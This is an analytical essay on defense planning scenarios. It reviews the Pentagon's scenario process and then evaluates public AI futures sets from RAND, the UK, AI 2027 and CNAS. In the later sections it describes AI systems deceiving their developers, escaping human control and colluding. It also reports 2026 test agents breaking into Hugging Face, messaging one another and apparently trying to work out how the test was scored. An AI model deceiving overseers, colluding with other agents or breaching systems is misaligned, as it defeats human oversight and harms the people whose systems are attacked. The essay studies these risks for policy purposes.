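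In *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, a RAND review that Congress requested, Davis (2016) points out that this sequence begins with a finished strategy. Scenarios that planners derive from a strategy can show whether the forces could carry it out, but they come too late to help leaders choose it.

The scenarios also lost much of their uncertainty before they reached the budget. The policy office described many possible difficulties, and the Joint Staff then picked one path through them so that a computer model could run it. Analysts were supposed to try other paths afterward but rarely did, because each one needed a new concept of operations and new data, which the offices had to coordinate again.

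This work grows quickly. In the island example, suppose the ministry wants to vary the length of the blockade, an ally's willingness to open its ports, the number of escorts under repair and the neighbor's use of missiles. With two settings for each, there are 2⁴ = 16 versions. If the offices need two months to agree on each version, they will take 32 months, and the ministry will have submitted at least two annual budgets by then.

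### Six conflicts built into the process

Fitzsimmons worked on SSA as a staff member in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and as a consultant to it. He identifies six conflicts between worthwhile aims that SSA's managers never permanently resolved.

| Conflict | What happened |
|---|---|
| Likely scenarios or merely plausible ones | Nobody could prove how likely a scenario was, so offices could argue over almost any assumption |
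| A few detailed scenarios or many simple ones | Staffs kept drifting toward detail |
| Long schedules or quick answers | New requests from senior leaders disrupted work already under way |
| Agreement or new ideas | Planners had to leave out drone swarms, for example, if current doctrine did not cover them |
| Future scenarios or current war plans | Separate staffs wrote them, and the two ended up competing for leaders' attention |
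| Civilian guidance or military expertise | The policy office and the Joint Staff disagreed over who should write the concepts of operations |

SSA's managers made repeated adjustments because they needed one another's agreement. A single manager with enough money and staff might have satisfied both sides of each conflict.

In 2005, the policy office shortened its scenarios because it thought the detail encouraged false precision and put off senior leaders. It also stopped listing alternative settings for the main variables, since analysts had not used them. Some participants saw this as admitting defeat. After the 2006 strategy review, managers added a library of smaller missions such as counterterrorism and security cooperation. SSA eventually produced dozens of scenarios and related documents, which covered more kinds of conflict than before but no longer included built-in variations.

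### The 2010 review

For two decades, the law required the Pentagon to review its strategy every four years and publish the result as the Quadrennial Defense Review. For the 2010 review, planners combined their scenarios into three alternative futures. Each future placed several conflicts and smaller missions on a single timeline of about a decade, so analysts could see when two operations would need the same forces.

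The timeline was an improvement because it showed when conflicts would overlap. A navy that looks at each conflict separately may find that a blockade needs 12 escorts and a war elsewhere needs 8, and conclude that 12 are enough. If the timeline puts both conflicts in the same year, the navy needs 20.

The review based its force construct, the formula for sizing the military, on the three futures. This is the clearest case of SSA scenarios shaping part of a published strategy. Fitzsimmons reports that, by some accounts, SSA's influence peaked around this time. He cites an article co-written by Kathleen Hicks, who had a stake in the work because she was deputy under secretary for strategy during the review.

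It is much less clear that the scenarios changed what the Pentagon bought. RAND researcher Raphael Cohen interviewed former officials about a dozen defense reviews. His *The History and Politics of Defense Reviews* (2018) reports that Robert Gates, then defense secretary, made the biggest program decisions in April 2009, before the review was fully under way. Gates ended production of the F-22 fighter, canceled a new presidential helicopter, and restructured the Army's Future Combat System, which he later ended. Some observers thought his 2009 budget was a more important strategy document than the review.

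Congress also set up an independent panel to check the review. The panel lacked the staff to model scenarios, so it took the force sizes from the 1993 review as a minimum, assuming that the world had only become more dangerous. Cohen adds that this choice suited the panel politically. The 1993 numbers were higher than the actual forces of 2010, which pleased the panel's Republicans, and they came from the administration in which its Democratic co-chairman had served. Conservative politicians and commentators later cited the panel's numbers to argue against defense cuts. The numbers were used more visibly in politics than many scenario studies, although no scenario analysis supported them.

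### The 2011–12 review

In April 2011, President Obama told the Pentagon to find another $400 billion in savings over ten years, and in August the Budget Control Act required slightly more. Leaders had to decide which missions the military could still afford, the kind of question SSA had been designed for. The new futures showed two force levels for each conflict, the number commanders would prefer and a more realistic number for when several wars were going on at once.

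Two teams, one on the Joint Staff and one in CAPE, prepared competing analyses for the defense secretary. Both based their work on current war plans and data from current operations rather than SSA scenarios, even though their offices helped run SSA and knew its products well. Davis gives the same account of CAPE's choice. He also reports some senior officials' objection that current plans are too closely tied to present-day thinking. Leon Panetta, who succeeded Gates that summer, then issued planning guidance after editors had removed every reference to SSA from a draft.

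That fall, a new working group tried the scenarios again. The policy office, which had argued for using them, helped lead the group. Many participants, especially the regional commanders, remained skeptical and continued to think in terms of the operations they were already running. Some senior leaders wanted to add hypothetical wars that appeared in neither the war plans nor SSA. The three futures were also too complicated for a series of meetings of about two dozen senior officials. The group finished with a tabletop war game, using scenarios its organizers had assembled from several sources, including SSA. By then it was November, and the Pentagon had to finish its budget.

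Fitzsimmons bases his conclusion that SSA had little influence on the budget or on the strategy published in January 2012 mainly on his own observations, which other participants helped him refine. He names 14 people who contributed, including Hicks and the head of CAPE, but his interviews were not for attribution, so readers can't tell who supported which point. He had advised the Pentagon's strategy office, part of the organization that wrote the scenarios, so he had little reason to exaggerate how much leaders ignored them.

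Cohen, who conducted his own interviews, traces the 2012 strategy to the budget law and to meetings between Obama and a small group of senior officials. He credits Admiral James Winnefeld, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with its new formula for two wars, in which the United States would defeat one enemy and either deny a second its aims or inflict unacceptable harm on it. The scenarios may still have changed what some participants believed, but neither account includes written judgments from before and after that would show such a change.

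Fitzsimmons also explains why leaders preferred current plans. A defense secretary regularly discusses operations and war plans with commanders, while scenarios set years in the future reach the secretary only a few times a year. Between the summer of 2010 and the spring of 2011, planners sent Gates three documents about the new futures to sign, but his deputy signed all three. None of the memoirs by Rumsfeld, Gates and Panetta mentions SSA.

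### The analysis office withdraws

Fitzsimmons and Davis date CAPE's withdrawal to 2011, when its director, Christine Fox, closed the team that modeled whole campaigns and decided that CAPE would stop producing the detailed data sets. GAO, relying on officials' recollections, gives 2012. One date may refer to the decision and the other to the end of the work. Either way, CAPE's leaders already doubted the process at the time of the 2011 review, which probably explains why their team ignored the scenarios. That choice may therefore be weak evidence about the scenarios' quality.

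Fox and other critics thought the models behind the data sets were so complex that even the modelers could not fully understand the results. Many also believed the services used the scenarios to justify programs they had already chosen. Davis adds that critics found the work slow and poor at handling uncertainty. They wanted analysts to study narrower, more pressing problems, such as how to get past modern air defenses or protect aircraft carriers.

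All the services formally objected to the withdrawal because they valued the shared data. Some senior civilians agreed, saying SSA had trained experts behind the scenes and tested whether the forces could carry out the strategy. They feared the services would work together less without it. After interviewing people on both sides, Davis accepted most of the criticism but thought the Pentagon needed to rebuild what it had lost. That seems right, since SSA could help hundreds of analysts do their jobs without helping the defense secretary much.

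CAPE's withdrawal made the remaining work harder. The services still wanted detailed data for their models, so some of that detail moved into the Joint Staff's concepts of operations, which then took longer to write. The Joint Staff stopped producing these concepts through SSA in 2015. CAPE had left because the scenarios had little influence, and its departure reduced that influence further.

### The Army's dispute over assumptions

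The services kept fighting over scenarios because money depended on the assumptions in them. Under the 2012 strategy, the military would no longer size its forces for long, large stabilization missions, which removed much of the argument for the size of the Army. According to Cohen, CAPE floated plans during the 2014 review for an active Army of 420,000 soldiers or fewer. This was some 170,000 below the Army's authorized strength at the height of the Iraq war. Officials disagree about how seriously CAPE meant the plans.

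General Raymond Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, responded by challenging the scenarios' assumptions about how many troops it would take to secure an enemy's suspected weapons sites and how much stabilization would follow a war. The Joint Staff and the services also disputed how easily forces could move from one war to another.

An assumption about how many ships can move from one war to another can be worth billions of dollars. Suppose a navy plans for two wars that each need 12 escorts. It needs 24 escorts if none can sail from the first war to the second, but only 18 if half can.

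The review settled on an Army of 440,000 to 450,000 soldiers if the automatic budget cuts continued. Cohen calls the review a compromise, and his account does not show how much the arguments about scenarios contributed to it. The dispute is still good evidence that the participants thought the scenarios could affect the budget, because a general is unlikely to spend so much effort on assumptions he expects to make no difference.

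The disputes that Cohen describes are not evidence that the scenarios were good. They were about how many forces familiar kinds of war would need, so their outcome would not have drawn anyone's attention to a war the planners had not expected. The review did not portray Russia as a major threat, and it appeared just as Russia invaded Crimea.

### What the auditors found

In an audit that ran from August 2017 to February 2019, GAO interviewed officials from the three lead offices and the four services, and compared what the Pentagon did with its own rules. By September 2018, the library had no detailed data set for any threat. The Joint Staff had retired all its concepts of operations that March, because they were outdated or did not match the new strategy. Service officials said that many of the planning scenarios for the main threats no longer reflected what those enemies could do.

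The work was slow partly because the offices wanted consensus and the services wanted precise data for their models. CAPE and Joint Staff officials said building and approving the detailed data set for one threat had taken one to two years.

New scenarios also came too late to influence either the new National Defense Strategy or the services' next budget request. The policy office stopped writing and updating scenarios from May 2017 to January 2018, while it worked on the strategy, so that any changes would match it. It sent the services short updates to three scenarios in August 2018. By then, all four services had finished the analysis for their budget request.

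Officials from both the lead offices and the services also told GAO that the services were reluctant to run or share bolder studies because they feared losing forces or options. The service officials' testimony is fairly convincing because it reflects poorly on their own services. Officials from the lead offices said the services used their part in drafting the documents to make sure that the forces they favored appeared in the starting point. If the island's navy writes 12 escorts into the common scenario and then varies nothing, its study will probably conclude that it needs 12 escorts.

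Few studies tested whether their results would hold under different assumptions. For example, all four services tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready for war, although GAO had reported in 2018 that the services would need four years or more to rebuild readiness. Suppose a scenario calls for 15 escorts and the navy owns 20. The plan works if 90 percent are ready, because the navy can send 18, but it fails if only 60 percent are ready, because the navy can send just 12. A study that assumes high readiness would not show leaders that the plan could fail in this way.

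Service officials also said they did not expect a bold study to change much, because salaries, existing contracts and other fixed costs take up most of each year's budget. They had few analysts and seldom assigned them to such studies unless senior leaders ordered it.

The Pentagon accepted all three of GAO's recommendations but said that SSA had been poorly implemented rather than fundamentally unsound. It also said that the services routinely ran sensitivity tests for their own use. Both sides could be right about the tests, because tests that a service keeps to itself don't help a defense secretary compare it with the other services. GAO left the assumptions it found most doubtful out of its public report because they are classified, so outsiders can't check how much they mattered.

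No office compared the services' requests as a whole. As a result, former Pentagon official Mara Karlin said in Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, "Right now, everybody wins." She said the three lead offices had retreated to their own corners of the building.

### What replaced SSA

According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, planners produced one last plan in 2017, but the Pentagon did not approve it for use. SSA then briefly became an informal group called the Defense Planning Analytic Community, which never produced a new plan. This group is probably the initiative the Pentagon told GAO it had started in response to the recommendations.

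In April 2021, the deputy defense secretary set up an Analysis Working Group to guide the Pentagon's analysts. In February 2022, the deputy secretary endorsed standards for analysis that supports strategic decisions.

- At least one case in a study must use the common starting point, which includes the approved planning scenarios, and analysts are expected to add cases that differ from it.
- Studies must offer leaders several options and state the main assumptions and limitations.
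- Analysts must test how the results change if new technology works better or worse than planned.

The working group can also give an independent assessment of any analysis behind a decision that goes to the secretary or deputy secretary.

These standards resemble what Davis had recommended in 2016. He wanted simpler models that leaders could understand and a list of standard scenarios, each with variations that would strain the forces in different ways. Fitzsimmons had instead proposed writing separate scenarios for separate purposes. The Joint Staff would keep detailed ones for weapons programs and base some of them on current war plans. The policy office would adapt these for strategy without asking other offices to approve the results. This would be faster, though a service that disliked a result could more easily dismiss it as the policy office's invention.

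On its website, GAO lists all three recommendations as closed and implemented. For the first, it credits the Pentagon with updating key scenarios and publishing new concepts and data for them. Otherwise it relies mainly on the two memos, and it notes that the second memo does not explicitly require the Pentagon to keep the scenarios up to date. GAO's decision therefore shows that the Pentagon adopted better rules. To learn whether the rules affect decisions, a reviewer would need records of cases in which the working group questioned a study and the deputy secretary then chose a different option.

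### Where the scenarios reached decisions

All four services told GAO they needed the scenarios and were still using them to prepare programs and budgets in 2018, after two of the three lead offices had left the process. This fits Fitzsimmons's explanation of SSA's mixed record. Someone setting the requirements for a new missile needs a detailed war scenario, stable assumptions and a source that other offices accept, all of which SSA supplied. A defense secretary weighing ships against brigades instead has to consider many different wars quickly and in rough outline.

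| Service | How it used the scenarios | What the analysis fed into |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Estimated the force size and mix that the approved scenarios required, then adjusted them to the money available | Yearly decisions on the Army's structure |
| Navy | Tested each kind of force against the most demanding scenario and compared the result with peacetime needs | Long-term goals for the fleet |
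| Air Force | Left most analysis to the staffs of 12 "core functions," such as air superiority | The yearly budget |
| Marine Corps | Used one scenario to develop and compare possible forces for 2025 | A new force structure in 2017 |

A single scenario can strongly affect the Navy's force goal. The Navy compares the force needed for the most demanding scenario with the force needed for peacetime duties, and bases its goal on the larger number. In a hypothetical case, peacetime duties take 14 escorts, a blockade takes 12 and a war elsewhere takes 18, so the goal is 18. Dropping the war elsewhere would lower the goal to 14, while adding five easier scenarios would leave it at 18.

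If planners set the goal for each type of ship by its own most demanding scenario, the total can exceed what any one war requires. Suppose the blockade also requires ten submarines, the war elsewhere four and peacetime duties five. The goal is then 18 escorts and ten submarines, or 28 ships, although neither war requires more than 22. That total may be sensible if the wars could overlap, but leaders should know where it comes from. A fleet goal is also only an intention until Congress funds the ships.

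The Marine Corps provides the most complete chain from a scenario to a decision. Its planners compared two possible forces in a war against a major power, and the resulting force appeared in an official list of units and personnel in February 2017. But the commandant had ordered that the review emphasize expanding information warfare, so the scenario may have settled the details of a change he had already chosen. The links are harder to follow in the other services. GAO asked each service for the main analysis behind its recent budget requests, and the Army and Navy provided none.

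The scenarios had much less effect on how the Pentagon divided its money among the services. In 2016, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs wrote that wars and major budget cuts, rather than SSA, had caused the large shifts in resources since the Cold War. Cohen likewise concludes that budget cuts drove decisions more than world events did.

One reason may be that a diverse set of scenarios lets every service argue for its own programs. Fitzsimmons draws on a study by the political scientist Arnold Kanter of how defense secretaries bargained with the services in the 1950s and 1960s. Eisenhower's strategy relied on nuclear weapons, so a service that wanted larger conventional forces had to attack the strategy itself. Kennedy's strategy called for options against many kinds of Soviet threat. Every service could say that its favorite programs provided such options, and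 the secretary had to refute these claims one by one.

Scenarios can have the same effect. If a set contains 20 different conflicts, a service can find a use for almost any weapon in at least one of them. A wide range of scenarios is valuable, but it helps leaders choose only if someone compares the options across all the scenarios, for example by calculating regret, and considers what each weapon adds for its price.

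The Air Force did something like this when its leaders ordered it to. For its 2019 budget request, analysts compared different rates of buying F-35 fighters with spending on munitions and base defense. They found that the Air Force would face less risk if it held F-35 purchases steady instead of increasing them, and spent the savings on munitions. GAO does not report whether the Air Force followed that advice.

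## How the main AI scenario sets score

Unlike the Pentagon's scenarios, the best-known scenario sets on advanced AI are public, so a reader can hold them to all five criteria.

### The sets

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures that could follow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. RAND published them in July 2025 to make American policymakers think about extreme outcomes, and the team chose them for their impact rather than their likelihood. The team read the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and revised them. Each future is a short story without dates, followed by a discussion of its assumptions.

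The UK Government Office for Science prepared its AI 2030 scenarios in 2023 so that officials could test policies against them. It developed five scenarios from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along.

- In "Unpredictable Advanced AI," developers release powerful open-source agents, and misuse and accidents cause serious harm.
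- In "AI Disrupts the Workforce," companies automate jobs with narrower systems and the public turns against them.
- In "AI 'Wild West'," many moderately capable systems spread, some of them built for crime.
- In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge," a very general system becomes embedded in the economy before anyone can test it fully.
- In "AI Disappoints," progress slows and investors look elsewhere.

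*AI 2027*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, appeared in April 2025. It tells a single story, almost month by month, that splits into two endings. A fictional American company uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, China steals one of them, and in autumn 2027 the company's staff find signs that the newest system is deceiving them. In one ending, the company races on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, which leaves a small group of Americans with enormous power. The scenario draws on trends in computing and AI performance, comments from experts, and tabletop exercises.

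The nearest thing to a new national security set in 2026 is *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines what the United States and China would face in four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both have it. Each phase is closer to an end state than to a full scenario. The paper also lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries, from faster economic growth to a loss of control over the technology.

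Smaller efforts include CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which grew out of a one-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office in 2025.

### Ratings and reasons

The ratings below are one reader's judgments, and no second rater has checked them. A reader who starts from different assumptions would probably disagree most with the ratings for challenge.

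| Criterion | RAND's eight futures | AI 2030 | *AI 2027* | CNAS's four phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Mixed: the assumptions are open to inspection, but the writers chose futures for their impact | Mixed: cautious in 2023, but AI has already passed the level imagined in "AI Disappoints" | Mixed: most steps have a stated cause, but the chain is long and its dates look early | Good: CNAS states limits on each way AGI could add to a country's power |
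| Internal consistency | Weak in places: in two futures labeled as halts, work on AGI goes on | Good: each story follows from stated settings of the same five uncertainties | Good: a monthly timeline with numbers makes contradictions easy to spot | Mixed: CNAS concedes that the phases may blur together |
| Challenge | Good: in one future an American lead provokes China to use force | Mixed: "AI Disappoints" went against the mood of 2023, while the others extended its worries | Strong: it contradicts the belief that governments will have years to react | Good: it disputes that building AGI first brings dominance |
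| Decision relevance | Mixed: the futures disagree about chip exports, but the writers compare no options | Mixed: the writers meant it for testing policy, but each department must supply its own options | Narrow: it turns on whether to slow one laboratory, a choice few people can make | Good: it sets out choices for each phase and makes recommendations |
| Range | Mixed: wide on who gains power, but without working cooperation or a world where AGI never comes | Good: the only set with a future in which AI falls short | Weak: a single path until autumn 2027, then two endings | Mixed: four stages of one race between two countries |

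The claim about capability in "AI Disappoints" has proved wrong, because the AI systems of 2026 can do far more than the scenario allows. Its other claim, that businesses would struggle to use AI well, is still open. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found mixed gains on particular tasks and no visible effect on national productivity statistics as of early 2026. A planner could therefore keep the scenario's slow adoption but pair it with very capable AI, a combination the British set lacks.

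The plausibility of RAND's futures depends partly on what AGI means. Pavel and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do all human tasks by 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer in the same survey was 2116 for the full automation of labor. A future with mass unemployment, such as RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage," requires employers to use the technology, but a future about an arms race requires only that the capability exist.

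### What decides between RAND's futures

Pavel and colleagues arrange their eight futures in a grid. One axis is whether several actors develop AGI or a single one leads. The other is whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development stops.

Only the first axis is a driver, since the second describes how each story ends. Suppose an analyst learns in 2028 that several countries are close to AGI. She can see from the grid that she is in the top row, but not which of its four futures to prepare for. To work that out, she needs the assumptions that Pavel and colleagues discuss after each story. The third column below summarizes those assumptions, and the last column applies them to a real choice, whether the United States should tighten export controls on advanced chips. Pavel and colleagues do not make this comparison.

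| Future | Who builds AGI | What decides the outcome | Would tighter chip controls help the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Companies in several countries | Allies jointly keep chips from rivals, and AI favors neither attack nor defense | Yes |
| 2. Cold War 2 | The United States and China | AGI is expensive, but China can afford it | Little, since China gets there anyway |
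| 3. The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and groups | AGI becomes cheap and spreads | No, because the controls fail |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | The United States and China, slowly | An accident leads to a treaty, which both evade | Unclear |
| 5. The New '90s | The United States | AI favors attackers, so Washington takes control of it | Probably |
| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | China leads in putting AGI to use | AGI suits centralized rule | Little, since China's lead comes from use |
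| 7. The AGI Coup | A few companies | AI systems escape human control and work together | No |
| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States leads | China fears falling behind for good | No, they help provoke China |

On this reading, tighter controls help in two futures, do little or nothing in four, do harm in one, and have an unclear effect in one. That is useful to an official who considers the controls a safe bet. It also shows her what to find out next, such as how close China is to making its own advanced chips and how its leaders interpret the controls.

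The futures differ much less on other choices. Research on keeping AI systems under human control would help in nearly all of them, and Pavel and colleagues conclude that safety work may be necessary however geopolitics develops. This advice is sensible, but it could be reached without eight futures. They also recommend keeping America's lead in research, although the eighth future shows how that lead could bring on a war. Their report offers no way to weigh the benefits of that lead against the risk of war.

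One problem is that the futures do not test a plan. Pavel and colleagues say they took inspiration from Assumption-Based Planning, but they examine the assumptions behind the futures, not those behind an existing plan. An agency would have to bring its own plan and check in which futures it fails.

Allied planners would find the set harder to use because its outcomes describe whether the United States or its adversaries gain power. A Japanese or Polish planner cannot tell from them whether her country is safer in "Cold War 2" or "The New '90s."

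RAND's Day After AGI exercises come closer to a real decision. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants face a crisis that also signals a shift toward a world changed by AI, and how a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Anyone running such an exercise should therefore settle both points in writing first or deliberately vary them between groups.

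### The missing combinations

The eight futures are less varied than they look. Their assumptions repeatedly involve three yes-or-no questions: whether AGI is expensive to build, whether people keep control of it, and whether the United States and China really cooperate. RAND's futures cover only three of the eight possible combinations of answers. In six of them, AGI is expensive, people mostly keep control and the two powers do not really cooperate. The exceptions are "The AGI Coup", in which control fails, and "The Wild Frontier", in which AGI is cheap and some systems also behave dangerously.

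| Is AGI expensive? | Do people keep control? | Do the two powers cooperate? | RAND futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 |
| Yes | No | No | 7 |
| No | No | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | None |
| Yes or no | Yes or no | Yes | None |

One missing scenario is a future in which AGI is cheap and obeys its owners. A government there would face well-equipped criminals and hostile groups but not disobedient AI, so it would need police, cyber defenses and laws more than new methods of controlling AI. "The Wild Frontier" includes both dangers, so a reader can't tell which one causes the chaos.

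The final set also has no future with real cooperation, and the interview materials show that some were dropped. Pavel and colleagues list the five futures they showed to interviewees, two of them under the heading "Governance Wins." In "The New Renaissance," people keep AGI in check and it brings an age of discovery. In the early "Corked Bottle," the world stops developing AGI because the risks seem too great. The final set omits the Renaissance, and in its version of "Corked Bottle" both powers secretly continue development. An earlier RAND set, in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), also included a worldwide consortium of governments, companies and universities, which has no counterpart among the final eight.

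Pavel and colleagues do not explain these changes, but likely reasons include that many of the experts doubted global governance could work and that the project looked for extreme outcomes. Still, the only attempt at a worldwide agreement in the set fails. An official negotiating with China could use the set to list what might go wrong, but not to work out what a successful agreement would need.

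Pavel and colleagues point out another gap themselves. Their set has no separate future in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over everyone else. They say one side usually gains more, so they covered that possibility within other futures. But a third country would lose power relative to both, whichever side gained more.

The grid also leaves out how fast AI improves once it reaches human level, which Sarma and colleagues treat as one of the three main disputes among forecasters. A government can pass laws and train inspectors if AI takes ten years to go from human level to far greater ability, but it may not learn of the change in time if that takes three months inside one laboratory. Any of the eight futures could happen at either speed, and the right preparations for each speed would be quite different.

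### Halts that do not halt

Some of the stories contradict their place in the grid. Pavel and colleagues define a halt as development stopping before AGI exists, so that it has no effect on geopolitics. But in "The Corked Bottle," both powers keep funding the work, look for military uses and consider breaking the treaty, which is a slowdown with large geopolitical effects. "Mushroom Cloud Computing" ends with China perhaps threatening Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the story never mentions AI development stopping, so the reader has to imagine a war that destroys the chip factories.

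"The New '90s" has a smaller contradiction. Washington takes direct control of AI because it is too dangerous to spread widely, yet the new data centers let small and large companies develop and deploy AGI. Both could be true if the government licensed every company, but the story does not mention licensing.

The contradictions probably come from filling every cell of the grid. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two axes affect each other, but they wrote a story for each of the eight combinations without screening out those that don't fit together. They could have left the last cell empty or described the war.

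### One dated story or several undated ones

*AI 2027* and the RAND set take nearly opposite approaches to the same problem. *AI 2027* dates its predictions, so readers can check them as time passes, whereas nothing that happens in 2028 could show that RAND's "Cold War 2" scenario was wrong.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organization behind *AI 2027*, published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario had expected the best AI agents to solve 85 percent of the problems in a well-known programming test by mid-2025, and the best result that summer was about 75 percent. The paper also found that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

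A planner can use the grade to estimate how far to move the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI systems match the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the expected pace, that would take about 35 months (23 / 0.65), moving the date to March 2028. This calculation assumes a constant pace, although in the scenario progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

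The writers graded their own work, and a prediction without numbers is easy to mark as correct. But they gave themselves poor marks on the measures that left the least room for judgment. Sarma and colleagues note that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Few scenario writers publish evidence against their own predictions, and nobody can grade RAND's or Britain's scenarios in the same way.

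The dates in AI 2027 came from a forecasting model, and an outside critic, a physicist who writes as titotal, found serious faults in it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025). Part of the model extrapolated the length of programming task that AI systems can complete and assumed that each doubling of that length would take 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, n doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. Ten doublings take about 33 months, 20 take about 44, and infinitely many take only 50.

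A model that assumes a shrinking doubling time predicts a dramatic result soon, almost whatever the starting point. If today's AI systems were a thousand times less capable than anyone thought, they would need about ten more doublings, and the forecast would slip by only 11 months. The forecast therefore depended mostly on that assumption, for which the evidence was thin. The group published a new model in December 2025. Sarma and colleagues similarly complain that, across the field, single teams produce influential models that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce.

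The model's faults do not necessarily discredit the story. AI could speed up AI research inside a company while outsiders see little, even if the dates are wrong. But many readers probably took the detailed timeline as a sign of careful forecasting, the same error the forecasters in Istanbul made.

A single story also gives readers no alternative to compare it with. Someone who read only *AI 2027* in 2025 would have learned a lot about a race between two laboratories but nothing about a world where AI is cheap and widespread. A set of undated futures avoids this problem, but it can be hard to prove wrong, because a reader who finds that no future fits events so far can always wait longer.

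Sarma and colleagues think that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 has "limited operational consequence" compared with the general shift toward earlier dates. This seems wrong for any program with a long lead time. If an agency needs three years to recruit and clear a team that can test dangerous AI systems, a team started in 2026 would be ready before AGI arrives in 2030 but not in 2027. They also warn in the review that many preparations would not be ready in time if the earliest forecasts are right.

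The two approaches are compatible. Pavel and colleagues could keep their eight futures and add to each an observable event that should happen by a set date if that future is coming about. For "The Wild Frontier," the test might be whether, by the end of 2027, a group with less than $10 million can train a system as good as the best ones from a year earlier. If none can, readers should take that future less seriously, or at least expect it later.

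### The sets against the events of 2026

Four developments in 2026 test the range of the three older sets.

- In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR, in its August investigation of the attack, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined in.
- OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It announced a broader pause in September after another incident.
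- On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*. The accord is voluntary.
- The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and, according to CNAS, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In September the two governments agreed to a regular dialogue.

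CNAS published its phases in late August, so it gets no credit for the attack or the May talks.

| Development | RAND's eight futures (2025) | AI 2030 (2023) | *AI 2027* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into outside systems | Partly: AI systems cooperate against their makers' wishes in "The AGI Coup," but only once they exceed human ability | Partly: autonomous agents cause accidents, but they are open-source ones that anyone can run | Partly: testers find that a model could break into servers and copy itself |
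| A laboratory pauses training | No: the only halts come from a treaty or the threat of war | No future turns on it | Yes: the slower ending depends on it, but in late 2027 |
| A voluntary accord between companies and government | No | No | No: a joint committee oversees the company |
| A dialogue between the United States and China | Partly: a treaty follows a disaster | Partly: relations between countries are one of the five uncertainties | Yes: the two sides bargain, but later |

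*AI 2027* does best, even though it has the narrowest range. It depicts people in a laboratory deciding what to do after finding that their system can't be trusted, and OpenAI's managers faced a version of that decision more than a year before the story's date. The match is loose and proves little, because the real pauses were temporary, while the pause in the story decides the fate of humanity.

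The Hugging Face attack also bears on "The AGI Coup," which assumes that AI systems can and will work together against human wishes. Pavel and colleagues wrote that they were assuming more cooperation than research had shown. METR's findings make that assumption more plausible. They offer less support for the rest of the scenario, because METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test would be scored, which is far from seeking political power.

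No set contained anything like the accord. In most of the futures, governments either take control of AI or fail to control it. The 2023 RAND set, for example, has one future in which American companies go largely unregulated and another in which Washington takes over. The accord falls between the two, since companies promise to check themselves with the president's blessing but no law compels them. An official deciding in October 2026 how far to rely on such promises will find no scenario about what happens when one company breaks them.

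### RAND's review and its advice on scenarios

Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of their review, while people supplied outlines, checked facts and revised. The people found invented references, wrong dates and overstated claims in the drafts, and each co-author then checked every citation. The review is still inconsistent in places. One chapter reports that the best systems had reached about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, by February 2026, but the next says they remained well below expert level on the same test.

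Sarma and colleagues mainly advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of betting on a date. Planners should choose futures that are plausible, serious and demanding, especially ones nobody has prepared for. They compare AGI to an attack on Taiwan, which military staffs prepare for even if they think it unlikely. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues admit that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution, so the amount still depends on a rough probability, as it did with the island's escorts.

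They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official learns little from "a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2030" and would learn more from how that chance changes if Congress restricts chip exports or funds safety research. This is the same demand as decision relevance, and the RAND futures would be better if they met it.

Sarma and colleagues use different evidence to decide when to act on each type of policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before those systems are sold. Help for workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages, provided that the government has built the programs in advance. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

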